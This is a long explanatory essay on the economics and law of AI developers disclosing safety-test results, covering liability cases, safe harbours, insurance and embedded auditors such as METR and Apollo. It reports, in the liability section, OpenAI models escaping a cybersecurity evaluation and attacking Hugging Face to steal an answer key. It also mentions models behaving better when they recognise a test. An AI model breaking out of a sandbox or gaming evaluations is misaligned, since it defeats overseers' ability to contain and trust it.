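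The group that saw everything could identify the one good system every time, but it delegated only 57.7% of its decisions to an AI. As a result, its members earned an average of 147 coins less than they could have, the value of about five correct answers. The partial rating didn't change how often people used an AI, but it helped them choose a better one. It raised earnings by about 36 coins per task, out of a possible 300, when three systems were bad, and by about 24 when six were. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

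The experiment tested only buyers. The sellers were simulated, so none chose silence, and prices were fixed, so a good seller couldn't charge more. The participants were members of the public with little experience of the tasks. A bank or a ministry can employ specialists to ask what a vendor has omitted, although Kuehnert and colleagues heard from one official who cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

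### Choosing not to know

A seller can also avoid discovering bad news by not testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that, paradoxically, a law requiring disclosure can discourage testing. Suppose that tests are free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has run the test and disliked the result, so the seller might as well test and publish. If the law makes sellers reveal whatever they find, buyers can assume that a silent seller is obeying the law and therefore hasn't tested. Silence then no longer implies a bad result, so the seller may prefer not to test.

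Polinsky and Shavell extended the argument to tests that cost money. In the example of the eight developers, a developer that tests its model under a duty to disclose is equally likely to sell it at $100, $80, $60 or $40. The average is $70, the same as the price of an untested model, so the test is worth nothing to the developer. If disclosure is voluntary and half the developers have tested, a developer with a bad result can hide it and sell at $63. Its average price after testing is about $77, against $63 for a developer that hasn't tested, so the test is worth about $13 a month per customer. Testing is worth more under voluntary disclosure both because a developer can hide bad results and because buyers are more suspicious of untested models.

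In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing has some value to a company even when disclosure is compulsory, because a company that knows its product's risk can set a better price. But this value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer companies test. When demand falls linearly with price, the information's value to the company under compulsory disclosure is only half its value to society.

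Companies therefore run more tests when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory. Some of the extra tests show that a product is safer than expected, and once the company publishes the result, people buy a product they would otherwise have wrongly avoided. Under compulsory disclosure, companies run fewer tests but must publish every result. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple condition that determines which. The benefit of extra testing is the strongest argument for leaving disclosure voluntary, because it holds even if every developer hides everything unfavourable.

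Other models give more support to a duty to disclose. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information, and that sellers should have to disclose. Some information only lets its owner learn early what everybody will learn later, and money spent on getting it first is largely wasted. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies this result, finding that compulsory disclosure is no longer best when an asset's owner knows more about it than buyers do even before investigating it, and that voluntary disclosure does better under certain conditions. AI developers are usually in this position, since they know how they trained a model before they run any safety test.

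Polinsky and Shavell's model also leaves out the main reason to test an AI system, because it assumes that a company can use a test to learn how risky its product is but not to make it safer. A developer that expects to save money by finding a defect early, as in the earlier calculation, still has that reason to test when it must disclose the results. A duty to disclose would mostly discourage tests for defects that the developer would have hidden and shipped. Users lose little when a developer skips those tests, since they would never have heard about a bad result.

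The duty could still discourage useful tests if it covered defects that the developer had already repaired. Each report would bring some risk of leaks and lawsuits, which could be enough to stop the developer from running a test that was only just worthwhile. A duty to report only the defects still present at release would discourage fewer useful tests.

Heavier penalties for silence may not increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages if buyers discover that it withheld an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, raising the damages or the chance of catching the seller made the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has kept quiet. This result applies to damages paid to the buyer, and a fine paid to the state might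 work differently.

### Making the tests compulsory

The obvious reply to Matthews, Postlewaite, Polinsky and Shavell is that the law can require tests as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a government that could perfectly control how much companies find out should make them reveal all of it, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do that. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress manufacturers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but needn't test for longer or check whether the smoke is poisonous.

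An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, and its list would go out of date faster. A list of compulsory tests written in 2024 would probably have included help with biological weapons and missed sycophancy. Models that recognise a standard test can also behave better during it than they do for customers. But the bicycle rule guarantees that somebody has tested the brakes, and an incomplete AI list would at least stop developers from claiming they didn't know about the dangers on it. Qualified outsiders who choose their own tests could cover some of the rest. The EU's Code of Practice takes this approach for the companies that sign it.

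American state laws come closer to the combination that worries the theorists, because they require large developers to publish the results of risk assessments but don't specify the tests. A developer can therefore have less to publish by looking less hard for defects. The main restraint on deliberate ignorance is the developer's safety framework, a set of commitments it writes for itself.

### When only an auditor hears

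All of these models assume that buyers see what a seller discloses, but buyers don't see what a developer tells an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. If the developer of the $100 model shows its excellent results to such an auditor, buyers learn nothing and still pay $70. The developer gains nothing from buyers by being open, so the others have no reason to follow and unravelling can't start. The developer of the $40 model likewise loses nothing with buyers by telling the auditor the truth.

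Confidentiality reduces the harm a firm risks by disclosing. Gilson thought that Verrecchia's argument mattered much less when one company buys another, because the two sides negotiate face to face and can sign confidentiality agreements. Kuehnert and colleagues found something similar in public purchasing, where one official recalled a vendor that had given imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship". A developer may therefore tell an auditor things that it would never publish, provided it wants the auditor's help.

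Buyers can react even if they know only that an audit took place. Developers with good models could hire auditors to stand out, and customers could begin to distrust companies that don't. But every signatory of the White House Accord has agreed to hire an auditor, so having one won't distinguish them from each other. An audit also doesn't show buyers how much the developer told the auditor.

A published result carries more information, though perhaps not much more. According to *Test Design*, pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. Suppose an auditor passes every model worth at least $60. Buyers will pay $80 for a model that passes, which is the average of $100, $80 and $60, and $40 for one that fails. The developer of the $60 model gains $20 from the certificate, but would lose $40 if it told the auditor about one more defect and failed.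 The developer of the $100 model could admit to a minor defect and still pass. A pass/fail certificate therefore gives the developers closest to failing the strongest incentive to stay silent.

*Test Design* finds that a public authority could improve the market by raising the standard for certificates. In the example, a standard of $80 would raise the price of a certified model to $90 and leave the other two at $50. Customers would learn more about the best models, but the developer of the $80 model could now lose $40 by disclosing a defect.

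An auditor could also make silence unravel in private. It knows which tests a large developer normally runs and, if it works for several companies, it can learn over time what gaps in their records tend to mean. Most buyers never get that feedback. If the auditor treated every unanswered question as a sign of bad results, a developer with good results would want to answer. This works only if the auditor's bad opinion has consequences for the developer, such as a failed audit, public criticism or a release delayed by the board.

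## How liability and legal protection change the payoff

In the three-step calculation, the expected cost of leaks and lawsuits was 30 in one case and 10 in the other, and the company benefited from telling the auditor only when the cost was 10. Which figure is closer to the real cost depends largely on the law. American courts can punish a company for releasing a product it knew was dangerous, and they can also hold it liable for a danger it should have found.

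### What a written finding proves

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford knew from crashing prototypes before it sold the car that the tank could fail in a rear collision at about 20 miles an hour. A repair would have cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981).

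Unlike compensation, which repays a loss, punitive damages punish the defendant and require worse conduct than carelessness. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co., the court held that conscious disregard for people's safety was enough, and Ford's own tests showed that it knew of the danger. If Ford had never crash-tested a prototype, Grimshaw's lawyers could still have attacked the design, but they would have struggled to prove that managers knew it was dangerous.

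California has since made punitive damages harder to win. A plaintiff now needs clear and convincing evidence, and must connect the conduct to an officer, a director or a managing agent of the company. A tester's note that never leaves the test team is therefore less damaging in court than one that reaches the people who decide on the release. Telling an auditor usually involves those people, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know.

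The earlier defect had a 5% chance of surfacing, and cost 150 to repair and an expected 100 to ship. If proof that the developer knew about it added punitive damages of 1,500 to the late cost of 2,000, shipping it would have an expected cost of 175. A developer that already knows about the defect would therefore repair it, as the punitive damages are meant to ensure.

A developer that hasn't tested yet, however, does better by not testing. With a 30% chance of such a defect, not testing has an expected cost of 30. If the developer pays 5 for a test that catches 80% of such defects and repairs the ones it finds, its expected total cost is 47, so skipping the test saves 17. If it could ship a known defect without extra punishment, skipping the test would save only the 5 that the test costs. A test that also added 10 to the product's value would then be worth running, but the threat of punitive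 damages makes it a loss.

### Whether the auditor's copy stays private

In the United States, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and a company generally loses the privilege by showing them to an outsider. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A company loses this protection only by giving the material to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one.

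Most safety testing qualifies for neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection, because the developer would run the tests anyway to decide whether to release the model. After hackers breached Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have obtained a similar report anyway for business reasons. Giving ordinary test records to an auditor therefore waives neither protection, but it does create a second set of files, including the auditor's own notes, that plaintiffs can subpoena.

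Those notes have little legal protection. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authorities wanted papers in which an accounting firm had assessed how a client might fare in a tax dispute. The firm argued that clients would stop being frank if the government could get such papers. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a privilege for auditors, saying that their duty is to the public. It doubted that clients would withhold information, since an auditor who can't get answers can qualify its opinion of the accounts, and few managers would risk that. An AI auditor has no comparable sanction unless a customer, an insurer or the developer's board cares what it concludes.

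The result was different in *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), where Dow Chemical's own lawyers had analyzed a disputed partnership and Dow had shared that analysis with its auditor, Deloitte. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Dow had kept its work-product protection, because Deloitte was neither an adversary in that dispute nor likely to pass the material to one. The court relied on accountants' duty of confidentiality to their clients. It also accepted that a memo written by Deloitte could contain protected material if it recorded the views of Dow's lawyers.

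The two cases suggest that a developer can share its lawyers' assessment of a defect with a private auditor at moderate risk, but should expect plaintiffs to get the auditor's test results. The AI auditor would probably need a contract imposing the same secrecy that accountants already owe their clients. That secrecy conflicts with the aim of independent publication, because an auditor who is free to publish looks more like a conduit to plaintiffs.

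Telling a government institute is riskier. The telecommunications company Qwest gave federal investigators more than 220,000 pages of privileged documents under confidentiality agreements, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that Qwest could no longer withhold them from shareholders who were suing it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered foreigners off Fable 5, so a developer's lawyers could reasonably treat it as a potential adversary.

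Companies have asked courts for a separate privilege covering honest self-criticism, mostly without success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California declined to shield a shipping company's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have plenty of other incentives to conduct them. The judges assumed that preventing accidents saves enough money to keep companies looking for hazards even when plaintiffs can read the results.

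### When the developer never looked

Ignorance of a defect is a poor defence in a negligence case. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. Florida's consumer protection statute treats a violation as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A plaintiff can therefore use a developer's knowledge of a defect against it and argue in the same lawsuit that it should have tested more.

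Florida used OpenAI's own published warning against it when it sued the company and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes when it received unsafe input. From this the state concludes that OpenAI had known of the danger since at least 2023. It also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, that it tested the model for one week rather than months, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team had described the testing as "squeezed". The complaint lists offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" among the company's unfair practices.

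The case also includes claims of negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Strict liability for a defective product doesn't depend on what the maker knew, so a developer can't avoid it by not testing.

The state also quotes OpenAI's public explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update and links it to five users who were harmed or caused harm. According to the complaint, one of them, 16-year-old Adam Raine, died by suicide on a day when Altman was speaking at a conference. That conference took place before OpenAI began releasing the update in April 2025, so OpenAI's admission can't describe the version Raine used. The state may have other evidence about the earlier version. But a company that publishes a candid account of one defect can expect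 plaintiffs to apply it to other defects.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. They accuse the company of advertising its product as safe when its design endangered children and other vulnerable people, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Iowa alleges that OpenAI recklessly released unsafe models, and Kansas cites the company's own admissions that its models had gone "rogue", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

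Testing can itself create liability, as when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. In an August letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states described the intrusion as an attempt to steal an answer key and cheat on a safety evaluation. The coalition told OpenAI to preserve every relevant document and to stop the testing until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Those documents may be damaging. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but had advised that stopping it "was not required". In a lawsuit, plaintiffs could use that advice as evidence that OpenAI knew of the problem, as they used Ford's crash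 tests against Ford.

Liability for failing to test encourages testing only if it is large enough to outweigh the danger of knowing about a defect. In the example with a 5% chance of the defect surfacing, damages for failing to test would have to raise the late cost from 2,000 to more than about 3,130 before testing became cheaper than ignorance. With a 20% chance, testing was already cheaper. Negligence law therefore matters most for defects that rarely come to light, but victims rarely sue over those defects.

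### Promises that shrink when they become enforceable

When a state can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, the company has a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain called OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which SB 53 makes enforceable, a watered-down version of the company's older *Preparedness Framework*. The wording of the two documents supports a milder version of that criticism.

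| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of models | OpenAI "will" work with third parties if it judges deeper testing warranted, and when available and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, including evaluators |
| Outside stress tests of safeguards | "Will", if OpenAI judges them warranted and good testers are available | "May", for models near or at a new risk tier |
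| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers agents that substantially advance capabilities | Covers some cases, where a model might get around oversight |
| Manipulation of people | Handled elsewhere | Included, with methods still exploratory |
| Release when the remaining risk is too high | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The older promise depended on OpenAI's own judgement, so to prove a breach, a state would have had to show that OpenAI thought outside testing was warranted, could have arranged it and didn't. The new wording makes no such promise, so a state could not accuse OpenAI of breaking it. The newer document isn't weaker in every respect, since it adds manipulation to the risks it covers and keeps a firm rule against releasing models whose risks exceed acceptable levels.

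OpenAI says that the new framework meets baseline legal requirements and that the older one stays in force for practices that go further. In practice, the company does more than either text requires. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Enforcement seems to have affected OpenAI's promises more than its practices. But if a launch becomes urgent, OpenAI faces no fine for dropping a practice it never promised.

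A company can't entirely prevent its promises from being used against it in court. In a complaint under an ordinary consumer protection law, Florida cites OpenAI's commitments in the Preparedness Framework, including third-party auditing of high-risk systems, to argue that the company rushed GPT-4o. Legislators who want outside testing could write a minimum into law instead of enforcing whatever each company chooses to promise.

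### How a safe harbour works

A safe harbour reduces the penalty for reporting a violation. The standard analysis is Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose that the fine for breaking a rule is 1,000 and the authorities catch one offender in five, so the expected fine is 200. If the authorities offer a fine of 195 to anyone who reports their own violation, offenders do slightly better by reporting. Deterrence hardly changes because the expected fine falls only from 200 to 195, and the authorities save the cost of investigating people who have confessed.

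The discount has to match the chance of being caught. If the authorities caught only one offender in a hundred, the expected fine would be 10 and nobody would confess and pay 195. If they forgave everyone who reported, a company could break the rule, report it and pay nothing. Robert Innes (1999) pointed out that offenders who report can also repair the damage sooner. For a defect in an unreleased model, early repair would be the main benefit of reporting.

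In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders know what they have done, but a developer may not know that its system has a defect. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2000) studied companies that must first pay to discover whether they are breaking the rules. If the fine is the same however the violation comes to light, looking for it can cost a company more than it saves. Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed making the fine depend on how hard the company looked or, where regulators can't observe that, on signs such as whether it reported and corrected the problem.

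Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, the state can't hold a company liable for a violation that the company discovers through testing, including red-teaming. This protection also covers violations found through outside feedback, or through internal review if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework. Companies get 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue.

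The Texas defence removes one penalty for looking for defects, but it does little to encourage disclosure. A developer can qualify without telling an auditor. The Act mostly bans building or deploying AI with a harmful purpose, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating, so few defects found in a safety test would be violations. The defence also applies only to the state's enforcement of the Act. Someone in Grimshaw's position could still sue for negligence and ask for the test results.

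The safe harbours proposed for AI audits mostly protect the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the protection creates no gap in liability. Such a rule would stop a developer from suing a tester who broke its terms of service, but it would not prevent a plaintiff from using what the developer told that tester.

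Other proposals would protect developers that obtain a certificate. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The bill failed, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which certification by one of up to five approved bodies would help a company in court without fully protecting it. These schemes reward passing an assessment, so a developer that might fail has good reason not to disclose a defect. AI Frontiers adds that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. To encourage disclosure, a safe harbour would have to protect developers for what they report, whether or not they pass.

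### Programmes that rewarded self-reporting

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine, although the agency may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The company must have found the violation voluntarily through an audit or a compliance system, report it within 21 days, normally correct it within 60, and take steps to prevent a recurrence. It must also come forward before the government or someone else would have found the violation. The policy excludes repeat offences and violations that caused serious harm. A company that meets every condition except finding the violation through an audit or a compliance system gets a 75% reduction in the punitive part.

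In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that reported went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators inspected them less. In a 2010 study of facilities under the Clean Air Act, companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

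In 2004, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that companies used the EPA policy mainly to report minor violations, often a failure to file paperwork. A company has much more to lose by reporting a serious violation it has hidden, and the policy offers no reward if serious harm has already happened. An AI safe harbour on the same terms might attract many reports of patched jailbreaks but few of defects that the developer planned to ship.

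Aviation has been more successful at getting people to admit mistakes. After a crash near Washington in 1974, investigators learned that another crew had narrowly avoided crashing because of the same misunderstanding weeks earlier, and that the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme and in 1976 handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names from each report before sharing the lesson. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes don't qualify.

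Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than 1.5 million reports with NASA. A pilot who suspects that a controller saw the mistake has an obvious reason to file, so the threat of detection matters here too. But NASA receives reports about hazards for which nobody would have been punished, which suggests that confidentiality and ease of reporting also encourage people to file. The number of reports can't show how many accidents the scheme prevented, because flying became safer for many reasons over the same decades.

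The AI proposals that Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected borrow from this approach. Kris Shrishak's proposal includes voluntary, confidential reports of near misses, limited immunity from fines, and a database held by a trusted third party instead of a regulator. Confidentiality may be harder to protect for an AI company than for a pilot, however, because so few companies train new AI models that a report about a model's behaviour could identify the developer even without its name.

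The FAA also lets airlines report their own violations, but this failed at Southwest Airlines. In 2007 Southwest told the agency that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks. It then flew them on more than 1,400 further flights while a friendly FAA supervisor let the matter pass. Other FAA inspectors took the case to Congress, and in 2009 the airline agreed to pay $7.5 million. The disclosure protected passengers only after someone other than the airline and its supervisor objected. A developer that tells its auditor about a defect and releases the model anyway would be in much the same position as Southwest.

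The American programme for price-fixing cartels offers the largest reward. Since 1993, the first company to report a cartel before an investigation begins has received automatic immunity from criminal prosecution, and its cooperating employees are protected too. The Justice Department received about one application a year under its earlier, more discretionary policy and about one a month after the change. Nathan Miller (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose around the time the new policy began and then fell below its earlier level. One would expect this pattern if the policy first exposed cartels and then deterred new ones.

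Cartel members confess because another member might confess first, leaving the rest to face heavy fines and prison. Detection is therefore a strong threat even when regulators inspect nobody. AI developers have no fellow conspirators, but their partners, employees and outside researchers may know about the same defect. Amazon's report on Fable 5 reached officials within days. If a safe harbour protected only developers that reported a defect before anyone else did, each outsider with access to a model would make it riskier for the developer to stay silent.

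Private lawsuits can undo this kind of bargain. Customers can still sue a cartel member that has immunity from prosecution, so in 2004 Congress also reduced the damages that a cooperating company has to pay them. Applications for leniency fell in Europe after the mid-2010s, and competition lawyers often blame the growth of private claims. An AI safe harbour that waived only state fines would still leave developers exposed to jury verdicts, which they fear more.

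Of the three American schemes, the EPA's depended most clearly on inspectors. Cartel members feared that another member would report first, and pilots had little to lose by reporting. AI developers currently face few inspectors. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may change that for the largest developers, because an auditor who reads test records might find a defect the developer had not disclosed.

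### Insurers as a substitute for a mandate

Insurance could push developers to disclose defects even when no law requires it. Companies that apply for cover must answer the insurer's questions, and concealing something important can let the insurer cancel the policy when a claim arrives. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to give up the policy. A developer that had to answer similar questions about known defects would risk losing its cover if it hid them.

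Miles Brundage, who founded an institute to promote AI audits, thinks insurers, investors and large business customers could create demand for them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The AI Underwriting Company, which helps fund his institute, has an interest in that outcome. When leaks and lawsuits cost 30, the developer lost 10 by telling the auditor, so an insurance discount for disclosing would make disclosure worthwhile if it were worth more than 10.

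Insurers may also care about harm that the developer ignores. In the Institute for Law & AI's example of fire insurance, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no credit for it, while a company that insures most of the street benefits from the neighbours' protection too. With only a handful of frontier developers, a few insurers could cover the whole industry and gain from sharing what they learned about defects. This works only for harm that somebody has to pay for. The institute's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argues for liability on the grounds that it grows automatically with the risk and leaves developers to choose the cheapest precautions. Insurers have the same incentive to reduce risk, but it has the same gaps, including harm that nobody traces to its source.

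So far insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought permission from regulators to restrict their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* traces the problem to missing information, since insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether customers have the controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security, so insurers could price the risk but did little to reduce it.

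An insurer therefore needs audits before it can encourage them. It also can't cover every cost of a written finding. California doesn't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, the liability that knowledge of a defect creates. Losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can pay, as Anthropic warned its investors. A large developer may also carry the risk itself, and then it has no insurer to encourage audits.

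AI Frontiers proposes making liability insurance compulsory, so that insurers would assess the danger with their own capital at stake instead of collecting a fee from the company they judge. This addresses both uninsured developers and auditors that want to please their clients. It is still a mandate, but the law would require developers to buy insurance and leave insurers to demand disclosure. Brundage and colleagues suggest a smaller step, in which governments require explicit cover for AI risks from the frontier companies they buy from. That would reach developers that want government contracts, if insurers were willing to sell the cover.

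## How the terms of an audit change what a developer reveals

The agreement between a developer and an auditor determines what the auditor can see and what it can publish. An insurer or a customer that relies on the audit needs to know both. If the agreement keeps everything secret, the developer risks little by admitting a defect, but outsiders learn almost nothing from the audit. If the auditor can publish whatever it hears, outsiders can trust the report more, but the developer has a reason to tell the auditor less.

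### Agreements now in use

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it used an assurance checklist, a set of questions that OpenAI answered about the model. The questions can cover facts that an evaluator needs but can't establish by testing, such as how the company trained the model. Developers also find it harder to leave out a defect when asked directly, because they have to answer, refuse or lie. But METR had to take the answers largely on trust, and a checklist covers only the defects that its writer thought to ask about.

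The public saw little of this exchange. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, later listed what METR had cut from its published report, including the exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR sent OpenAI on August 1, six days before the release. He said that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions, and that a company review was reasonable for a document METR never intended as formal oversight.

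In October 2026, Anthropic went much further, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment staff, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They are embedded assessors, auditors who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company can't veto what METR publishes, but can require it to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

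Only METR has these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, each on different terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire analyses the internals of models, mainly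 for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

| Term | GPT-5 checklist, August 2025 | METR inside Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, plus the company's answers to set questions | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Selected models, data and staff, different for each assessor |
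| Publication | After company review | No company veto | By the assessors, though OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Wording of the checklist removed | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions |
| Power to hold up a release | None | None | None |

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Both companies pick their own assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the team. A developer will speak more freely to people it has chosen, but outsiders can't tell whether it chose them for their judgement or their discretion. An auditor also knows it may not be invited back after a harsh report, so the developer doesn't have to threaten it. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group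 Humane Intelligence, made a similar point in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, saying that evaluators have privileged access and know "that it comes at a cost".

METR partly avoids this problem. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it accepts free use of the companies' models for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A developer could therefore damage METR's work by cutting off access, though it couldn't bankrupt METR.

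Other assessors have closer business ties. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may well meet this standard, but it still has a valuable relationship to protect. Critics cited by Tom's Hardware compare the situation to accounting, where the best-known case is Enron. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for consulting and other services than for the audit itself.

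Goodfire doesn't quite fit the term "auditor". OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. thezvi thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. A developer has good reason to show a contractor its worst defects, because the contractor will help fix them, so developers may disclose more under this arrangement than under the others. Outsiders will learn only what Goodfire publishes during the work.

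### What the auditor may see

Wide access alone doesn't make disclosure worthwhile for a developer. In the earlier example of an auditor already at work, the developer gained 20 by disclosing a defect but lost 30 from expected leaks and lawsuits, so silence was better by 10. If the auditor also has a 50% chance of finding the defect in the company's records, disclosure makes a difference only half the time. The gain then falls to 10 and the loss to 15, so silence is still better by 5.

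The developer switches from silence to disclosure only if it would lose something by being caught. Suppose the auditor is allowed to publish that the developer knew about the defect and hid it, and the developer would lose 20 if that happened. This adds 10 to the expected loss from staying silent, so disclosing is now better by 5. The developer would still stay silent if the auditor had wide access but no right to publish, or had full publication rights but saw only what the developer handed over.

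Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to combining the two. OpenAI's agreements restrict access much more, although Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. The researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

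Employees know which questions an auditor should ask. An engineer who thinks a test was too easy can mention it informally, even if it isn't on any checklist. OpenAI's employees also had a recent reason for caution, because the company had fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and they now argue that the new agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

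The company's lawyers had their own reasons to limit such conversations. California had sued OpenAI that week over the breach and dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and informal remarks in an assessor's notes could be hard to explain away in court.

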